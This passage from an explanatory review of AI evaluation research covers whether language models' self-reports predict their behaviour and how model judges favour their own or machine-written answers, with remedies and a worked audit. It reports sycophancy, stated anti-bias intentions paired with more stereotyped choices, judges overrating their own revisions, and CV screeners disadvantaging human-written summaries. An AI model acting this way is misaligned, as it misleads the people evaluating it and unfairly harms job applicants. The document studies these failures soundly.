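Many of the same researchers later questioned whether their first test had been fair. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues point out that broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The earlier study had also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so a model couldn't refer back to what it had written about itself.

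The *Theory of Planned Behavior* is an alternative to Big Five questionnaires. It explains an action by a person's intention to do it, which depends on their attitude to the action, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. Its questionnaires name the exact action and setting. A Big Five item might ask whether someone is cautious in general, while a planned-behavior item asks whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, stated intentions correlate with later behaviour at about 0.47.

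Kocielnik and colleagues tested eleven models on versions of the four tasks above. For each task they wrote two questionnaires about opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. Varying the questionnaire, temperature, system prompt and random seed gave about 54 observations per model and task. They calculated a correlation within each model, then averaged across models.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between them averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. Under the same conditions, the Big Five trait that best predicted each task had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Across 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three correlations were statistically significant, fewer than chance would produce, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

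The 0.40 comes from comparing one model with itself under different prompts and settings, while the human figure of 0.47 comes from comparing different people, whose intentions vary in strength. The two figures therefore measure different things, although Kocielnik and colleagues describe the 0.40 as human-level. A model could score well on the within-model comparison even if its self-reports were useless for deciding which of two models takes more risks.

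### When the questionnaire is out of sight

The good results in a shared conversation may arise because the questionnaire is still in the model's input during the task. If a model has just answered questions about standing by its own judgement, those questions and answers may influence its reply to a user who disagrees with it, as an instruction would. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated everything with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the other settings the same. The last column of the table shows how well a model's behaviour in one arrangement matched its behaviour in the other.

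| Task | Self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the relation disappeared. The models' self-reports were still fairly consistent between the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but whether a model gave in to the user depended on whether the questionnaire was in the conversation. An audit that asked about sycophancy and tested for it in the same conversation would have found that models mostly do as they say, but that finding wouldn't have applied to a user who starts a new chat.

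Self-reports of honesty kept most of their correlation with later behaviour, making them the best evidence that a self-report can predict it. The researchers call this result provisional. For the other tasks, the two questionnaires describe opposite ends of one scale, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of a model's general answering habits. The two honesty questionnaires cover different traits, calibrated confidence and stable confidence, so the same subtraction can't be used to check the honesty result.

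For implicit bias, the relation persisted but was negative, with a correlation of −0.59. Under the settings where a model most strongly stated an intention to avoid bias, its choices tended to be more stereotyped, so anyone who took the stated intention at face value would be misled. Kocielnik and colleagues say their theory predicts this result, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But people's stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation, about 0.15 to 0.25, so the negative correlation isn't the typical human pattern. Including this task lowers the overall correlation in a shared conversation from 0.40 to 0.25.

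They suggest that the surviving relations between self-reports and behaviour arise because training shapes both. But training is the same for every run of a given model, so it can't be the whole explanation. Something that varied between runs, such as the system prompt or the temperature, must have changed both the self-report and the behaviour, though training may determine how a model responds to those settings.

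Correlations also vary widely between models. When results were pooled across tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive correlations in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 in a shared conversation to −0.14 in separate ones. It was the only model clearly above chance in *The Personality Illusion*, which also used separate conversations, so its success there doesn't seem to carry over to a different questionnaire. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation was negative even in a shared conversation, at −0.53.

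Giving the models characters to play didn't restore the lost relations. With 30 different characters, self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but the nine models that had lacked a clearly positive correlation still lacked one. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Kocielnik and colleagues think self-reports can help in choosing between models, because they found that models with different self-reports also tended to behave differently. But with eleven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be distinguishable from chance, and Contreras found almost no such relation across 25 models. The two studies' questions differed, though. Contreras wrote his items for models, which answers the complaint about human vocabulary, but most of them still describe general tendencies rather than one action in one setting. No one has yet asked a large set of models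 about specific actions and compared their answers with human ratings of those actions in separate conversations.

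## What does the bias do to rankings and training, and what reduces it?

A biased judge changes a ranking only if its bias is larger than the gap between two models, so rankings are most vulnerable where models score closely, as some did on HealthBench. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4, judging chatbots on 500 hard requests, ranked another version of GPT-4 second, whereas people's votes on Chatbot Arena had ranked that version fourth. People had voted on a wider range of requests, so that version may have deserved part of its rise.

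Self-judging can also exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models judge their own answers to questions about long texts. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, compared with 66% based on the answer key, while the weaker models underrated themselves.

### Models that screen CVs

The best-known evidence from outside AI benchmarks concerns job applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs people wrote before chatbots were common. They removed the summary at the top of each CV and had language models write a new one from the rest. A judge model then compared its own summary of a candidate with the original human-written one and picked the stronger.

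The researchers measure bias as the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the other. After adjusting for features of the text such as length, tone and vocabulary, they found a bias of between 67 and 82 percentage points for the five larger models. GPT-4o's bias was 82 points, which means it picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%.

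Those text features are a poor substitute for quality, so the researchers also recruited 18 people to compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B still favoured their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human-written ones. This is good evidence that the models are biased against human writing, but weaker evidence that they prefer their own. When another model had written the rival summary, DeepSeek-V3's adjusted bias was only 12 to 15.5 points, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. No model had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's when measured against the annotators' choices.

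Most of the large effect may therefore come from a shared tendency among models to rate machine-written prose above human-written prose. An applicant who writes without a chatbot would be at a disadvantage either way, but using the same chatbot as the employer might bring little extra advantage.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, each entered once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judge, and the judge chose four of the ten entries. The abstract reports that candidates with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper elsewhere uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points. If 60% is a ratio, entries with the judge's summaries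 filled about 2.5 of the four places on average, but if it is the difference between the two selection rates, they filled 3.5.

### Revising by one's own verdicts

In *self-refinement*, a model writes an answer, criticises it, and revises it in response. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models do this for up to ten rounds on translation, maths, and writing a text that included about 30 given words. A model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the previous version.

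As GPT-4 and Gemini revised their translations over ten rounds, they gave their own work higher scores, but its quality, measured by similarity to a reference translation, did not rise. A human annotator scored 50 translations from Yoruba before and after the revisions, on a scale from −25 to 0. On average, GPT-4 overrated its first attempts by 8.1 points and its final versions by 14.6. For Gemini, the gap grew from 9.6 points to 17.6.

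GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the annotator scored the translation −11. After two revisions, the translation still referred to four rats and still reversed the course of the illness. The annotator again scored it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

Revision brought some real gains. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round of revision, although the model's own estimate rose faster. Translations also became more fluent and easier to understand, but not more accurate.

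The rule for keeping revisions would widen the gap even without favouritism, although Xu, Zhu and colleagues describe the growing gap as amplified self-bias. Suppose every draft deserves 6 out of 10, and the judge's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the model keeps the highest-scoring of eleven drafts, that draft will score about 7.6 on average but still deserve 6. The same would happen if an unrelated model did the scoring. Part of the growth therefore comes from selecting on noisy scores, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

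The models did improve their translations when a separate program gave them accurate criticism. The program could see a correct translation, and it reported where the errors were and how serious they were, but not how to fix them. With this help, GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice in two rounds. Most users couldn't use this method because it requires a correct translation to begin with. But the result suggests that poor judgments of their own translations held the models back more than an inability to revise.

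### Training on one's own verdicts

Developers can also have a model write several answers to each request, score them, and train on the ones it rates highest, a method called *self-rewarding*. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested the scoring step on translations from Yoruba with three open models. As the number of candidate translations rose from 1 to 32, Llama-2-7B's overrating grew from 8.8 points to 20.9 and Mixtral's from 12.4 to 18.5. The same selection effect applies here, because a larger pool contains more answers that scored too high by chance.

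They didn't train a model on the data, so the result shows how misleading the data would have been, but not what a model would have learned from it. The 2025 experiments on preference leakage did train models, and some judges favoured models trained on those judges' own answers. A developer who uses one model both to write training answers and to judge the results could therefore see progress that doesn't show up in other judges' scores. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better, but they haven't tested this.

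### Juries of different models

The most popular remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury of models from different families and combine their verdicts. If each juror favours only its own answers, the others will usually outvote it or dilute its score. Verga and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with a jury of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5).

On three sets of factual questions, the jury agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. It also cost seven to eight times less. However, Haiku alone reached 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87, so most of the gain came from replacing GPT-4 and very little from combining votes. GPT-4 was also sensitive to its instructions, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73.

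Pombal and colleagues tested a jury of five larger models, one from each of five families. On code, GPT-5 had a self-preference ratio of 20.15 when judging alone, and the jury's ratio for GPT-5's programs was 4.18. The jury needs three votes to pass a program, so each time it passed a faulty GPT-5 program, at least two models from other families must have been wrong too, perhaps because GPT-5's errors are hard to spot. On instructions that a program can check, the jury didn't significantly reduce the ratio for any member.

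The paper attributes most of the improvement to including accurate judges, but its analysis doesn't support this. The analysis predicts the average of the jury members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the jury's combined verdict, and it finds that more accurate members have higher ratios.

### When the jurors share an error

Suppose three jurors are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 10.4%. If they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is still wrong on 20%, and the two extra jurors add expense without improving accuracy.

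Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real juries fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap in their errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ̄]

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

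All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Voting as a jury, the nine were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer would need to know which judge is best to benefit from this, and Kohli identified it from the same answers used in these comparisons. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and that of independent judges.

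Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because the 100 people disagreed on many of the items. If 55 of them chose one label and 45 another, nine models that agree with the 45 all count as wrong. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found a lack of independence, with a jury of three general models repeating 82 of the 83 confident mistakes made by a specialised judging model.

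A larger jury doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges provided only about two effective votes on the same kind of task. Choosing judges that differed from one another helped somewhat. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two strong models that duplicated the others with weaker ones. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, but the variety of the jury's errors, by their measure, rose by 25% to 56%.

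The number of effective votes measures how much the jurors' errors overlap, not how accurate the jury is. A jury with only two effective votes can still dilute one member's favouritism, but it can't remove a preference that all its members share. If every juror prefers machine-written prose, as the CV results suggest, the jury will rank a person's summary below a machine-written one.

### Excluding a model and its relatives

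A simpler rule is that no model judges itself. This stops a model from favouring its own answers, but related models may still favour them, and that bias can be just as strong. On code, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed program by gpt-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, as one by an unrelated model. When gpt-oss-120B was the judge, the ratio was 9.0 for GPT-5's programs and 6.0 for its own.

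Excluding models from judging themselves can create a new bias if different judges then score different models. Suppose three equally good models, A, B and C, judge one another. A gives every answer a 5, while B and C give every answer a 7. If no model judges itself, A gets two 7s and averages 7, while B and C each get a 5 and a 7 and average 6. A comes first only because its own low scores don't count toward its average. To avoid this, a developer comparing two models can exclude judges from both models' families, so that the same judges score both.

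This may rule out the most accurate judge, and models from different families can still be related. A model from another company may have been trained on the judge's answers, and developers don't always disclose their training data.

### Hiding who wrote an answer

Removing names and labels takes almost no effort, and it prevents the shift in scores that occurs when a prompt calls an answer "your own". It doesn't help if the judge recognises its own style. To disguise that style, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. In cases where that answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the judges recognised their own answers less often and picked the rival's more often.

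The judge's answer was the wrong one in every case, so making it worse would have had the same effect. To check for this, the researchers showed the altered answers to other judges, whose verdicts changed much less. People also rated the two versions as equal in quality. A full test would also include cases where the judge's own answer is right, because a good disguise shouldn't reduce the votes for that answer.

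Disguising the rival's answer more thoroughly, by having the judge rewrite it in the judge's own style, made the judge more likely to pick its own wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. No paraphrase can hide that agreement without changing what the answer says. Rewriting also makes no sense for essays or letters, where style is part of what the judge should assess.

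Telling the judge to ignore authorship takes even less effort. In the CV study, Xu, Li and Jiang told judges not to consider whether a person or an AI had written a summary. Llama-3.3-70B's bias fell from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's fell only from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60.

### Correcting the scores

If a judge overrates its own answers by a known amount, a developer can subtract that amount, but finding it is hard. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed over 10,000 scores for ten models' diagnoses, far more than experts could provide. It used a jury of three models to score everything, then adjusted the results to match 300 scores from expert panels. The jury had been consistently stricter than the experts, and this kind of adjustment can correct a consistent error.

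Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, correct scores without any human ratings. Their method builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison counts. With K at 32, a win against an equally rated rival, where the expected result is 0.5, adds 16 points.

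UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) uses a small neural network to adjust both K and the result for each comparison, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge would give. If the judge votes for an answer that closely resembles its own, the network can make the vote count for less. For example, if K is cut to 10 and the win is lowered from 1 to 0.7, the same victory adds only 2 points. The researchers trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all judges.

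On 100 new requests, correcting the judges' ratings with the network raised their average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the ratings they got from the others. Afterwards, the range was from 15% below to 4% above. The narrower range is weak evidence of accuracy, because the network's training rewards agreement. The higher correlation with human rankings is better evidence, but an average of several judges usually does better than a single judge even without a network, so the fair comparison is with a plain average of the ten judges' ratings.

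UDA also requires more computation than a single judge, since every judge must assess the pairs and write its own answer to each request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may make an unusually good judge slightly worse and may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

### Changing the judge's internal activations

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to self-preference. In one version of the method, they averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B when it judged fairly, subtracted the average when it wrongly favoured itself, and added the difference to the model's activations during new comparisons. In another, they used optimisation to find the numbers to add.

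The judge compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which summary was really better. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original choice. A good method would score high in the first column and low in the other two.

| Method | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
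| Averaged, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The abstract highlights the 97%, but the averaged versions reverse nearly all of the judge's choices of its own summary, whether right or wrong. They mostly replace the judge's preference for its own summary with a preference for its rival's.

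Suppose the judge wrongly chose its own summary in 20 of 100 comparisons, rightly chose its own in 40 and rightly chose the rival's in 40. The averaged method with authorship hidden would fix nearly all of the 20 errors but add about 44 new ones. The optimised method would leave about 39 errors in total, and ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the judge on examples of good verdicts, would leave about 18. The paper's figures for a warning in the prompt look like a mistake, since they would mean that the warning reversed every correct choice of the judge's own summary and none of the incorrect ones.

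The experiment covers one small judge and one task. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outside users can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-5.

### Remedies that correct the wrong thing

A remedy can lower the measured bias without making the judge fairer. The CV study also tried a jury, adding two very small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, to each main judge. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 points to 30. But if the two added models had voted at random, they would have outvoted GPT-4o a quarter of the time and cut its bias to 41. Random votes could therefore account for most of the improvement, and they would overturn good verdicts at the same rate as biased ones.

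The same problem affects attempts to hide authorship. Roytburg and colleagues reran Mahbub and Feng's reading task with three of its judges and added their control for hard questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave 33.5% of its votes to its own wrong answers, but it gave about 41% to other models' wrong answers, so the first figure is not evidence of self-preference. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with 30% and 36.5%. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

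A developer who sees only Llama-3.1-8B's 33.5% might adjust the judge until the figure falls to 15%. The judge was already harder on its own wrong answers than on others', and the adjustment would make that difference much larger. It would probably also make the judge reject more of its own right answers. The judge's main problem is that it can't solve some of the questions, so a reference answer would help far more than hiding who wrote each answer.

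The prompt that has judges compare answers criterion by criterion also calls for caution, because researchers tried it only on judges that favoured themselves. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered the raw rate of harmful choices much more than the controlled rate.

### A worked audit

Suppose a team wants to know whether its model, Elm, gives better answers than a rival, Oak, and uses Elm as the judge. All the numbers in this example are invented. The team has verdicts on 1,200 requests, each of which stayed the same when the answers changed places. It picks 200 of the requests at random and has three people vote on which answer is better, without telling them who wrote what. On the other 1,000 requests, the judge prefers Elm 62% of the time. The results for the sample are:

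| | People prefer Elm | People prefer Oak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers Elm | 88 | 40 | 128 |
| Judge prefers Oak | 16 | 56 | 72 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

In the sample, the judge picks Elm 64% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time. The judge therefore overrates Elm by 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19. Its verdict also differs from people's on 56 of the 200 requests, so correcting its average won't make its individual verdicts reliable.

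The obvious correction is to subtract 12 points from the 62%, which gives 50%. However, this estimate has a margin of error of 7.8 points, and the human votes alone have one of only 6.9. The subtraction makes things worse because it brings in all the noise in the judge's verdicts. A better formula gives those verdicts less weight:

estimate = people's share + w × (judge's share on the other 1,000 − judge's share in the sample)

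Setting w = 1 gives the simple subtraction. The estimate here is most precise when w is about 0.39, which gives 52 + 0.39 × (62 − 64), or about 51%, with a margin of 6.3 points. The team could have reached the same precision with 240 human verdicts and no judge, so Elm's 1,000 verdicts improved precision as much as about 40 more human verdicts would have.

That is a small benefit, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses.

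The team can't yet call the 12 points self-preference, since Elm, the judge, may simply like long answers and also write them. To test this, the team takes the 96 requests on which people preferred Oak's answer to Elm's and adds answers from a third model, Pine. People prefer Oak's answer to Pine's on 80 of them. On those 80, Elm prefers its own answer to Oak's 34 times and Pine's answer to Oak's 22 times. It prefers only its own answer to Oak's on 18 requests, and only Pine's on 6. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time, so Elm probably favours its own answers, unless they were closer in quality to Oak's than Pine's were.

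The team should report that Elm and Oak are about level, with Elm preferred on between 45% and 58% of requests. It should also check each subject separately. If half the sample is coding and half is advice, the judge might overrate Elm by 2 points on coding and 22 on advice, and a single 12-point correction would be wrong for both. If the team then rewrites the judge's prompt to bring its verdicts closer to the human votes, it will need new human votes to test the result, because a prompt chosen to fit these 200 requests will match human votes better on them than on others.
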